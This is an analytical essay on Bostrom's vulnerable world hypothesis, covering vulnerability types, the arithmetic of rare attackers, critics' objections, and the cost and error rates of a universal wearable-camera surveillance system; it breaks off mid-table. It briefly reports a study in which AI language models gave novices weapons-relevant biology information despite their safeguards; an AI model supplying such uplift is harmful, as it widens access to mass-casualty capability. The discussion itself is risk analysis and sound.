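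The vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes from this story. It is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. First, governments cannot reliably stop even illegal acts that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. Second, they cannot count on one another's cooperation when vital security interests are at stake. Third, people and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

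Bostrom sets a high bar for devastation. A death toll of 15 per cent of the world's population is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. Losing more than half of world output for over a decade would be far worse than the Great Depression, when output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He gives no overall verdict on surveillance. He does argue that the hypothesis is a reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Someone who puts that probability at 5 per cent should therefore give the reason about a tenth of the weight that someone who puts it at 50 per cent does, and both still have to weigh it against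 the drawbacks.

He finds that several milder remedies each work only in some cases. Deterrence fails against the apocalyptic residual even if the police catch every culprit, so the finding that certainty deters better than severity is little help here. Secrecy fails when other people can make the same discovery. Giving up technology in general would mean stopping invention almost everywhere, which he considers a catastrophe in itself. He finds it more sensible to give up particular lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but would also make it easier to produce material for bombs.

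### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts possible black balls into four types, and the remedy differs for each.

| Type | Example | Who causes the damage | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nuclear weapons | Individuals or small groups | Preventive policing in every country, with global governance to deal with states that refuse |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that escapes retaliation | A few powerful states | Global governance |
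| 2b | Much worse global warming | Very many people, each doing slight harm | Global governance, with penalties after the fact |
| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | People who meant no harm | Caution before the first use, and restraint by everyone who could repeat it |

Surveillance of individuals is central only to type 1. In that case, states would have to watch people closely enough to stop anyone who began preparing an attack. Bostrom imagines a system of wearable cameras for this.

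In type 2a, quite ordinary people can do the damage. During the Cold War, each superpower had missile submarines that the other could not expect to find and destroy all at once, so whoever attacked first could expect retaliation. If some invention had made submarines easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each side would have had reason to strike first. Even without such an invention, the danger may have been high. President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, although some scholars of international security think the risk was always very low. Bostrom also sees a possible type 2a vulnerability in a race to build superintelligent AI, in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone less careful.

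Bostrom accepts control after harm only for type 2b, in which many people's actions add up to catastrophe, as with greenhouse gas emissions. Even then, governments cannot rely on goodwill. Suppose that some act saves each person who does it a small share of their income, and that civilization collapses if half the world's people do it. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt that many. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took 2 per cent to tempt them instead of 1, this would avert disaster only if the saving lay between those two figures. A tax larger than the saving would work over a much wider range, provided that nearly every state collected it. Some type 2b harms might spread too quickly for this to work, such as a growing mob that kills anyone who refuses to join it.

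A bomb test in 1954 shows how a type 0 disaster could happen. American scientists expected the Castle Bravo device to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would not contribute. In 1942, Manhattan Project scientists had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and had calculated that it would not. They were right, but a similar mistake in that calculation could have been catastrophic. Neither surveillance nor punishment would do much to prevent such a disaster, since everyone involved would be doing authorized work that they believed was safe.

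### How small chances add up

The case for prevention in type 1 rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose that *n* people are able to carry out an attack and that each has a probability *q* of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that one of them refrains is 1 − *q*, and the chance that all of them refrain is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. So:

chance of at least one attack in a year = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

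If *q* is one in a million, the results are:

| People able to attack | Chance of an attack in one year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | More than 99.9% |

Nobody has measured *q*, so one in a million is only an illustration. Attacks also wouldn't be fully independent, because one might inspire imitators or provoke a crackdown. But for any fixed *q* above zero, the chance that at least one capable person acts approaches certainty as the number of capable people grows.

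Reducing the number of people who want to attack works well while few people have the means. If 10,000 people are capable, halving *q* cuts the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. With a million, the risk falls only from 63 per cent to 39 per cent, and with ten million it stays above 99 per cent. Bostrom therefore sees most value in screening during the first few years of a dangerous technology, when only specialists in certain laboratories can use it. The anthrax case suggests that even during those years, screening requires somebody to look at the records.

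Over the whole range of type 1 dangers, he estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive each attack would be. He suggests that if a new technology let an average person kill at least a million people, the true figure might be about equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. Killing 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people, would take 1,200 attacks at the bottom of that scale and one at the top. The number of attackers needed therefore varies about a thousandfold.

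Now suppose that 1,000 people would attack if they could. The number needed for devastation is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. With 1,000 attackers, devastation follows in every case. Halving their number to 500 prevents it only if the number needed lies between 500 and 1,000. On a scale where each tenfold step has the same length, a halving covers about 0.30 of a step (the logarithm of 2 in base 10). If the uncertainty covers *k* steps:

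share of the risk removed by halving = 0.30 ÷ *k*

That is 10 per cent when *k* is 3 and 5 per cent when *k* is 6. Even removing nine in ten would-be attackers covers only one full step, which is a third of the risk when *k* is 3.

These figures apply when the number of would-be attackers starts at the top of the range. If there were 100 of them and the range still ran from 1 to 1,000, halving their number would remove about 15 per cent of the risk. The even spread also reflects ignorance of how many attackers devastation would take. If research established that it would take about 700, cutting their number from 1,000 to 500 would remove the danger entirely.

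### Would enough people attack?

Most violent groups want something specific, such as territory, a change of government or revenge on a particular enemy. A weapon that kills a billion people would rarely help them get it, and governments can deter many of these groups or negotiate with them. People who want mass death for its own sake are much rarer, and they are probably less well connected and less competent. It already seems possible to cause far more harm than anyone has, which suggests either that catastrophes are harder to cause than they seem or that few people have both the wish and the ability to cause one.

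Aum Shinrikyo came close to combining the means and the will for mass killing, with a sarin plant and leaders willing to use the sarin on commuters. Bostrom notes that Aum and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. Even a very small number of people who can't be deterred from mass destruction would be enough for his argument. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million fits that description, which would mean more than 8,000 people worldwide.

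The peaceful record also offers little reassurance about a world in which many people can cause a catastrophe, though it offers some about a world in which few can. Suppose that 10,000 people have been able to cause one for the past 20 years and none has done so. Those 200,000 person-years without an attack are still consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a rate of up to 15 attacks a year per million capable people. If a million people gained the same ability, an attack at that rate would be almost certain within a year.

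The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group, since people enter it because of their experiences. He proposes that totalitarianism is an important cause. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He recommends resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalizing the people they have damaged, and adds that heavy surveillance might itself produce more such people.

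The case for the effect depends heavily on a novel, and Ćirković himself calls for more research on how deradicalization could work. By Bostrom's arithmetic, even a very successful programme would leave most of the type 1 risk in place. Ćirković answers that it would give us more time, and that devastation probably requires some minimum number of attackers. That is a fair point about weapons that destroy one city at a time, but it does not help with a pathogen that one team could release.

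### Is destruction becoming easier?

The arithmetic is alarming only if the number of capable people grows. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that it does in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). People often warn that guns, germs, aircraft and computer hacking let smaller and smaller groups do more damage, but Hanson had not seen a data series showing this trend. He quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person acting alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also cites the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon have about the same theoretical lethality per dollar. The heavier weapons also need large support teams, and Sandberg saw no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do.

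Hanson's second worry comes from the lawyers' saying that bad cases make bad law. An extreme but unlikely scenario that calls for more governance is very hard to weigh against an equally extreme one that calls for less. This difficulty limits Bostrom's rule that the reason for surveillance is as strong as the hypothesis is probable, because the rule gives little guidance to people who have no idea what the probability is.

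Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, is more troubled by the hypothesis, but he shows in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) why its probability is so hard to estimate. The hypothesis covers all possible future technologies, which nobody can survey. Even the invention of a cheap doomsday device would prove only that such a device was possible, not that it had been nearly inevitable. Nielsen contrasts the hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if governance stays as it is. He sees a continuum between the two views, and complains that many technology enthusiasts assume the friendly one without arguing for it.

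The best answer to Hanson's point about the missing trend is that trends predict discoveries poorly. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry and knew a great deal about explosives, yet he predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen thinks this was reasonable to believe without knowing the new physics, since the bomb worked by bringing together two lumps of metal that a person could carry.

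Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so someone who understood the chemistry might be able to set the whole surface alight with a little oxygen and an intense spark. The inhabitants would have had no past accidents to warn them. Nielsen has done only basic checks of the chemistry, and the example shows that such a hidden danger is conceivable but isn't evidence that one exists on Earth.

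By his figures, the American B83 nuclear bomb cost only about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars, including its development. Electricity with the energy of a one-kiloton explosion costs roughly $50,000. Nuclear weapons therefore stay out of private hands mainly because one ingredient, the nuclear material, is scarce, not because their destructive power takes too much energy or money.

In biology, a lack of knowledge and skill is one obstacle to causing harm, and AI may be lowering it. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who could use AI language models with novices who had only the internet. They worked on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets that allowed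 a comparison, they also did better than experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than the novices using them, so people were not yet getting the most out of them. Despite the models' safeguards, almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting information that could also serve a weapons project.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a large randomized trial that put novices in a real laboratory. The paper explains this choice by noting that computer benchmarks don't measure the hands-on skill that laboratory procedures require, and don't show whether a beginner can get expert advice from a model and apply it over a long, complicated task.

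This matters because making a weapon requires every step to succeed. Suppose a project has five necessary steps and a novice has a 20 per cent chance of managing each. The chance of completing all five is about one in 3,000. If AI raises the chance to 80 per cent at one step, the overall chance rises only to about one in 800. If AI does so at all five steps, the overall chance rises to about one in three. Better answers to biology questions could therefore add very few capable attackers for some time, and then a great many once AI helped with the last difficult step. Zhang's result is good evidence that AI widens access to knowledge, but it doesn't show a fourfold rise in the number of people able to make a weapon.

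### Could protection arrive first?

New technology brings defences as well as weapons. Vaccines, better masks or a stronger immune system could each reduce the harm from an engineered plague without surveillance. If every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn, there is an argument for drawing faster. Suppose the urn holds one dangerous ball and one antidote. If people draw them one at a time, the dangerous ball has an even chance of coming first, but if they draw both together, they always have the antidote when they need it. When the dangerous ball does come first, drawing faster shortens the wait for the antidote. With 10,000 capable people and *q* at one in a million, a ten-year wait carries a 10 per cent risk of an attack, and a five-year wait carries 5 per cent.

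The weakness of this argument is that an antidote does nothing until people have it. An attacker needs to succeed only once, in one place, whereas a vaccine may have to reach billions of people. Suppose that an antidote takes ten years to invent after the weapon appears and another five to distribute. Doubling the speed of research cuts the wait only from 15 years to ten, because distribution still takes five. If faster research also doubles the number of people who can make the weapon, the chance of an attack during the wait rises from about 14 per cent to 18 per cent. Some weapons may have no affordable antidote at all, in which case the world would stay vulnerable however fast research went.

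Bostrom prefers to change the order in which technologies arrive, an approach he calls differential technological development. Researchers and funders would hold back work that makes destruction easier and speed up protective work, such as monitoring for outbreaks. The two can be hard to tell apart, since research on cheaper vaccines may also make pathogens easier to produce. Nielsen adds that markets supply too little protection because the people who pay for it receive only a small part of the benefit. He suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others, and considers whether a tax on dangerous AI could work somewhat like a carbon tax. He also notes that a technology's danger depends on the society around it. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade, so a black ball in one society might be a grey one in another.

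Ćirković would go further and try to identify dangerous technologies before anyone invents them. He proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, that would show what each invention depends on and which ones are dangerous. Analysts could build it from patent records, surveys of experts and computer models, and governments could then steer research away from the worst branches. He answers the objection that technology as a whole is too complicated to map by pointing out that a good car mechanic does not know every part of a car but does know which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail. He also cites confident predictions that proved wrong, such as Orville Wright's statement that no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris.

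It is easy to find examples of pessimists who were proved wrong, but Ćirković concedes that they do not show that mapping is possible. Where the basic science is known, as with new ways to enrich uranium, a map seems practical and useful. The inhabitants of the magnesium planet could not have used one until they understood the chemistry, and by then they would already have been in danger. A detailed map would also be a list of promising weapons, so its makers would face Szilard's problem of warning people about a danger without teaching them how to create it. Nor could a map stop a state or laboratory that decided to develop a dangerous technology anyway. Ćirković would presumably reply that it would at least show a government where to look, which is cheaper than looking everywhere.

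### Fragile systems and the language of security

Society might be at risk even if the urn contains no black balls. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim proposes a fifth type of vulnerability, in which useful technologies accumulate until society depends on too many things that can fail. His basic model resembles the formula for attackers. If a system needs all of its parts and each can fail independently, the chance that the system fails is one minus the product of the parts' chances of working. A system with 100 parts that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of failing.

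A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could borrow from its neighbours if one of them was missing. A modern farm may rely on satellites, imported chips and software on distant servers. Many other farms use the same systems, so neighbours may be unable to help when one fails. Firms often do not know what they share. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which had shut down. Manheim argues that firms will underinvest in resilience because they can lose no more than they own, which is also why lawsuits deter them too little. Moderate precautions may even make matters worse over time, because rarer failures let people build larger and more complicated systems before the next one happens.

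Preventive policing would not stop this kind of collapse, because nobody is plotting it. Manheim recommends spending on resilience and looking for hidden dependencies. Waiting for harm has some merit here, since small breakdowns reveal weak points, as the pigment shortage did. Total collapse would also require many simultaneous failures and no simpler system to fall back on. Manheim presents these conditions as assumptions, and acknowledges that engineers have made computer networks robust by design.

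Other critics object to treating such possibilities as security matters. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, accepts security as the right frame for dangers to human survival but wants it to protect humankind as a whole. He warns that a national security approach could make the dangers worse. That might happen in Type 2a, where each state that arms itself against a first strike gives its rivals more reason to fear one.

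In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) question even this broader version. They draw on a theory in international relations that leaders make exceptional measures seem legitimate by describing something as a threat to survival. If governments treat every risk to civilization, however distant or uncertain, as a direct and close threat, they can justify emergency powers against conditions in which harm might one day arise, and such powers have no natural limit. Hobson and Corry regard Bostrom's hypothesis as the most dramatic example of where this reasoning leads. They also fear that a powerful few would pursue their own interests in the name of humanity.

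Ćirković considers this a misunderstanding, because the measures Bostrom discusses grow with the danger. That is a good defence against the charge that Bostrom wants universal surveillance now, but a weaker one against the worry about who would judge the danger, since a government that wanted wider powers would have reason to exaggerate it.

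## How universal preventive surveillance would work

Bostrom imagines a system of wearable cameras to address type 1 dangers and calls it the High-tech Panopticon. The name recalls Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any cell without the prisoners knowing.

In Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and cameras that point in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, the system relays the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag to ask for an explanation or a better view, and can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Anyone who carries on after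 repeated warnings may face arrest. People may take the tag off only in places with other sensors, which would include most indoor spaces and vehicles.

Bostrom allows for variations. Glasses could replace the necklace, and might be useful enough that people wanted to wear them. A random panel of 100 citizens could watch an anonymized feed, which would go to the authorities if at least ten members thought it deserved investigation. A cheaper version would tag only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern", but it would work only if the attacker was already on the list. The US Army gave Bruce Ivins a security clearance three years after the anthrax letters, so he would probably not have been on such a list.

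### Recording and uploading

Mobile phones already report their position to the network, and street cameras cover many city centres, but neither shows what someone is doing at home, as a worn camera can. For *NextMe-800* (2026), a dataset for predicting personal behaviour from video, one volunteer wore camera glasses over 126 days and recorded 795.5 hours, an average of 6.3 hours a day. The volunteer paused to charge the glasses and during activities that did not suit recording, and 18 of the days have no video. Even with a willing wearer, the glasses captured only about 40 per cent of a 16-hour waking day, and someone planning harm would also have reason to cover the lens.

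Sensors in buildings would close many of these gaps. For example, bedroom cameras could monitor people while their tags charged overnight. But somebody would have to install and maintain sensors in nearly every home, workshop and car, which is a much larger job than handing out tags.

The volunteer's glasses took only one picture a second, but with sound and eye tracking the recordings filled 8.5 terabytes. That is about 24 megabits per second of recording, or 170 gigabytes for a 16-hour day. Compression could reduce this greatly, since a warning system may need less detail than a research recording keeps. At one megabit per second, the same day would take about 7 gigabytes. The tag could also analyse the pictures itself and upload only the suspicious ones, but officials could not then go back and check for anything it had missed.

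Roughly two billion people do not use the internet, and many of them live where connections are poor or too expensive. A tag without a connection could store its recordings and upload them later. By then an attack might be over, and the recording would only help detectives solve it.

### Recognizing preparation

Software that identifies people is fairly mature. Police in London, for example, use live face recognition to compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. According to Guzik and Marx's *Global Security Surveillance*, spectators at the 2018 World Cup in Russia needed an identity card with a photograph, a passport number and a radio chip. But a first-time attacker would not be on a list, and identifying people does not show what they are building.

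In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, Bostrom suggested that AI could go further by combining private messages with face recognition, gait recognition and credit card records. He thought that one giant model given all this data could infer fairly accurately what each person was doing and intending to do. Research from 2026 shows which parts of this task are still difficult.

One difficulty is noticing small things. *NextMe-800* explains that most models reduce video to about one frame a second, and that faster sampling adds little when the aim is to describe an action. That rate is probably enough to recognize that someone is cooking, but a model could miss a label that is visible only briefly. Earlier tests of finding objects in first-person video used short clips in which the objects appeared often and predictably. *LongEgoRefer* (2026) is more realistic because it uses hour-long videos in which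 an object may appear only briefly. The model is still given a description of the object to find, whereas a surveillance system would often have to work out which objects mattered.

Memory is another difficulty. An attacker's preparations may take months, so the software has to connect a delivery in March with a piece of equipment in June. *EgoProbe* (2026) tested a range of models on continuous first-person video and found that they had trouble recalling things over long intervals, confused similar events, and often remembered the gist of an event but not the exact detail. In the panopticon, such mistakes could lead the software to miss a real plot or report one that didn't exist. A searchable log of purchases and objects would help, but only if the software had recorded the right detail in March, before anybody knew that it mattered.

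### From alarm to arrest

The number of officers needed to review alarms depends mainly on how often the software is wrong. Officers would also have to understand what the wearer says, either directly or through translation software. About 7,000 languages are spoken worldwide, and most have far less material for training software than English or Mandarin.

Asking for an explanation can clear up an innocent misunderstanding, but it also tells a guilty person that the police are watching. Aum Shinrikyo's leaders attacked the Tokyo subway because they had learned of a coming raid. Someone holding a flask of a dangerous virus could respond to a warning by opening it. For the worst weapons, officers might therefore have to send police before asking for an explanation, which would make false alarms more frightening and expensive.

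Some American police forces already send drones to emergency calls before officers arrive. A drone can look through a window, but it cannot search a cellar or take away a flask, so trained people would still have to be nearby. Many rural areas are hours from the nearest specialist police unit.

Most of the panopticon's parts exist in some form, but no country has connected them into a system that watches everyone and sends help within minutes. Many of the international cases that Guzik and Marx describe began with a specific lead. The online drug market Silk Road avoided the authorities for years by using anonymizing software and Bitcoin. Then Australian customs officers intercepted drugs in the post, and police arrested the trader who had ordered them. The arrest gave investigators access to private messages and to other users' personal information, including their Bitcoin accounts, which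 helped them to follow the site's founder. With the panopticon, the authorities would not need such leads. Bostrom notes that they would not need to break anyone's encryption either, because they could see what people typed and what appeared on their screens.

### What $140 a year would buy

Bostrom writes that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output. He gives the $140 figure as an example and does not calculate it from component prices. For 8.2 billion people, the total would be about $1.15 trillion a year, which is less than 1 per cent of world output only if that output is above $115 trillion.

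World output at market prices was about $117 trillion in 2025, so the system would cost 0.98 per cent of it. In 2019, when the paper appeared, output was about $88 trillion and the cost would have been about 1.2 per cent. Bostrom's claim has therefore become narrowly true since he made it. However, American consumer prices rose by about a quarter over those six years. If the cost of the system had risen with them, it would now be about $175 per person, or again 1.2 per cent of output.

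At purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for a dollar buying more in poorer countries, world output is a little over $200 trillion and the share falls below 0.6 per cent. This measure suits wages, because an officer in Dhaka earns far less than one in Oslo. Market prices are a better guide for chips and cameras, which cost much the same everywhere. In poor countries, the share would be far above the world average. Where output is $1,000 per person, $140 is 14 per cent of it, so richer countries would have to pay most of the cost there.

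A tag that recorded one frame a second for 16 hours a day would produce 21 million frames a year. Even if the whole $140 went on analysing them, the analysis would have to cost less than $7 per million frames. That target would be easier to reach if a simple program in the tag screened the frames and passed only unusual scenes to a more capable model.

The figure may also leave out several large costs:

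- sensors for the places where people may remove their tags
- networks for regions that lack them
- officers to review alarms, and others to supervise the officers
- police units close enough to arrive in time
- repairs, replacements and the work of finding people who refuse to wear a tag

Each extra $10 per person per year adds $82 billion to the annual cost. If a household of four needs $400 of indoor sensors every five years, and one person in 20 receives a $200 police visit each year, this would add $30 per person, or about $250 billion, and bring the total to 1.2 per cent of output.

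Bostrom expects the system to save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. That might be true in a rich country that spends heavily on all three, but a country that would have to give up 14 per cent of its output could not save nearly that much on prisons. Still, the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2024, so frightened governments could probably afford the system even at twice Bostrom's price.

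### Time, visibility and resemblance

According to Bostrom, whether the police could stop an attack in time depends on how long the weapon takes to prepare and use, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from activities that society wants to allow. Dangerous projects differ widely on all three.

| Project | Time needed | What a tag could show | Lawful activity it resembles |
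|---|---|---|---|
| A real nuclear bomb | Usually years, if the builders must enrich uranium | Industrial equipment, rare materials and many helpers | Very little outside the nuclear industry |
| Bostrom's imaginary bomb of glass, metal and a battery | Perhaps an afternoon | A few household objects on a table | Repairs and hobby electronics |
| An engineered pathogen | Weeks or months | Deliveries and laboratory work, but not what a tube contains | Vaccine research |
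| Destructive software | Minutes to months | Text on a screen | Programming and security testing |

Real nuclear bombs meet all three conditions so well that universal surveillance would add fairly little. In December 2014, Moldovan police and the FBI arrested six people over the sale of 200 grams of unenriched uranium, part of a larger deal worth 2.5 million euros. According to Guzik and Marx, an officer posing as an Islamic State representative needed 20 meetings to win the seller's trust. The uranium was rare enough to attract attention, and the police had time to act because the sellers moved slowly.

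Bostrom designed the panopticon for the imaginary bomb, which is a much harder case. Prevention depends on the time left after the first recognizable step. Suppose that a bomb takes three hours to build but looks like a radio repair until the last 15 minutes. The software, the officer and the police then have 15 minutes in total to stop it. If a patrol needs 20 minutes to arrive, it will be too late to save the city, even if the cameras are perfect and the officer is honest and alert.

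Police may have plenty of time to stop someone making a pathogen, but video reveals less about the work. A researcher moving clear liquid between tubes might be making a vaccine or a weapon, and the video doesn't show the genetic sequence in the tube. The system would have to combine the video with orders, computer files and the researcher's stated purpose. A strange order for plague bacteria exposed Larry Wayne Harris well before anyone saw him handle them. If a laboratory project takes 60 days and becomes recognizable on day 50, the police still have ten days, so slow and careful review could work.

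Software leaves the clearest trace, since every instruction appears as text, but an attacker and a company testing its own defences can use the same program. The only difference may be whether the target's owner has given permission. An attacker can also copy and run a finished program in seconds. Someone who has an AI agent write the program may type a single vague sentence, while the agent works on a distant server that no tag can record. Surveillance would then have to cover the machines that act for people as well as the people themselves.

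Bostrom thinks a state that made full use of today's technology could plausibly protect itself against a considerable part of the range of type 1 vulnerabilities. That seems reasonable for projects that take weeks and involve unusual equipment. For quick projects with ordinary materials, better cameras help much less than police already nearby.

### Building it before anyone needs it

The system would also have to exist before the danger appeared. Bostrom expects it to take many years to build, plus more time to win political support, but the warning might come only hours or days ahead. He imagines a leading laboratory publishing a result in *Science* and a popular blogger soon explaining how anyone could use it for mass destruction.

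He sees two ways countries might come to accept such a system. They could drift into it, as consumer products, advertising and the wish to prevent crimes such as child abuse each added a little more monitoring. Or an obvious threat could frighten them into a crash programme. The second route has the advantage that people would know why they were giving up their privacy, but the programme might well come too late.

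One compromise would be to build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom admits that this carries some of the dangers of using it, including the risk that a later government turns it on for its own ends. A system that had never been used would also be unlikely to work as soon as it was switched on, because engineers would need large amounts of video from ordinary life to teach the software what innocent behaviour looks like, and officers would need practice.

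### How Bostrom has described the idea since

In April 2019, Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell published *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*. The article reported that Bostrom had argued for mass surveillance in a TED talk and suggested that "we implement" a system of necklaces. Bostrom told the paper that his work "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He said it observed that a general ability to protect civilization from black balls would require extremely effective preventive policing, supported by mass surveillance, and ways to solve the worst problems of global coordination.

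The transcript of the TED talk *How civilization could destroy itself* supports Nick Bostrom's account that he was not recommending the surveillance necklace. He asked the audience to imagine it, joked that calling it a "freedom tag" would make it "go down better", and stressed the "huge downsides" and "massive risks" of mass surveillance and global governance. Readers who thought he was recommending it misread him, but not badly, because he also named preventive policing, with everyone constantly monitored, as one of two general ways to make the world safe and said that the world would probably need both.

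In *How vulnerable is the world?*, a 2021 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, Bostrom and van der Merwe repeated the scenario without the $140 estimate and did not judge whether the benefits outweighed the harms. They wrote that if a weapon were destructive and easy enough, even one person escaping the network would be "completely unacceptable". The volunteer with the camera glasses would have failed to meet that standard several times a day.

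By 2023 Bostrom was putting more emphasis on the danger from those doing the surveillance. He told UnHerd that a global surveillance dystopia that nobody could ever overthrow might itself be an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. In a 2024 podcast conversation, republished as The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, he said he had chosen the tag's name to emphasize its Orwellian character. He thought AI could already analyse what whole populations wrote and said, which had once required a human analyst for each suspect. Asked for an attractive version of a closely watched world, he suggested a small village, where everyone knows how everyone else behaves and a swindler cannot simply move on to the next victim. He said he instinctively sided with individuals who defy the state, but on reflection he was closer to agnostic about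 what would make the future go best.

More recently, in Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, Bostrom said that AI and biotechnology were still "at least a little bit off" from being able to destroy civilization. If he is right and the panopticon would take many years to build, a government that wanted it ready in time would have to start before anyone could show that the danger existed.

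## Finding a few plotters among billions

Nearly everyone under universal surveillance would be innocent, which makes even very accurate software less useful than it sounds. How much less depends on the base rate, the share of monitored people who are planning an attack. Bostrom uses a figure of one undeterrable person in a million. If all of them were planning an attack, there would be 8,000 plotters among the world's 8 billion people.

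Suppose that the software flags 99 per cent of plotters and has a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, meaning that it wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would find 7,920 plotters along with about 8 million innocent people, so roughly one flagged person in a thousand would be guilty. The general rule is:

guilty flagged ÷ innocent flagged = (guilty ÷ innocent in the population) × (catch rate ÷ false alarm rate)

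Here the catch rate divided by the false alarm rate is 990, so a flag multiplies the odds of guilt by 990. That would be excellent for most purposes. But the odds were a million to one against before the flag, so they are still about a thousand to one against after it.

Banks use similar software to find stolen cards, and it works well. *How to Not Catch Terrorists*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2007), explains that thieves steal and misuse about 1 per cent of American credit cards each year. In every 10,000 cards, the software in the example would flag 99 stolen ones and about ten good ones, so about ten flags in 11 would be right. Schneier says success also requires a well-defined profile to search for and false alarms that do little harm. A bank can clear up a mistake with a phone call, but a mistaken police raid on a suspected bomb factory could get somebody killed.

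One in a million may also be too high, because Bostrom's figure covers people who would attack if they could, and most of them may never start preparing. If only one in a hundred of the 8,000 were preparing an attack at any given time, the software would flag 79 of them and the same 8 million innocent people, so only about one flag in 100,000 would be correct.

### How accurate the system would need to be

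Bostrom suggests that once attackers had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Leaving aside whether that could ever be right, this ratio would allow 792,000 innocent people to be jailed along with the 7,920 plotters, a false alarm rate of about one in 10,000. The software in the example would have to raise a tenth as many false alarms without missing any more plotters.

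At that standard, each prisoner would have about a 1 per cent chance of being a plotter. Bostrom says frightened states might try another policy with a similar threshold, locking up anyone whom "unreliable indicators" give more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He also mentions a milder version that would only keep such people away from the necessary equipment and materials. False alarms would then do much less harm, but this version would not work for a bomb made from a battery and some glass.

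The 80 plotters whom the software misses are a bigger problem if one team can start a pandemic. The system would have to catch more than 99.9875 per cent of plotters to bring the expected number of misses below one. If the expected number were exactly one and misses were independent, there would still be a 63 per cent chance that at least one plotter escaped. A 99 per cent chance of missing nobody would require a catch rate of about 99.99987 per cent. Engineers can usually raise the catch rate by setting the software to flag people on weaker evidence, but this also produces more false alarms.

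The example so far assumes that the software screens each person once, but the panopticon would screen everyone continuously. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people each day and an officer needed five minutes to review each case, the reviews would fill about 83,000 eight-hour shifts a day. If each officer worked 220 days a year, the system would need nearly 140,000 of them. Employing them would be a fairly small expense for a system that costs more than a trillion dollars a year.

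Keeping false alarms that rare would be much harder than paying the officers. At one frame a second, a tag would record 57,600 frames in a 16-hour day. If the software judged each frame separately, it could wrongly flag no more than about one frame in 58 million. Judging whole activities instead would allow a higher error rate, but it would still have to be very low because people do many things in a day. Even if only 0.1 per cent of people triggered a false alarm each day, about 31 per cent of the world's population would trigger at least one in a year, assuming the errors fell at random.

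### Second looks and repeated observation

An officer and then an inspector can check a flag before it leads to an arrest. Suppose the officer passes on 95 per cent of the plotters and 1 per cent of the innocent people, and the inspector passes on the same shares of those who remain.

| Stage | Plotters still under suspicion | Innocent people still under suspicion | Plotters missed so far | Share of suspects who are guilty |
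|---|---|---|---|---|
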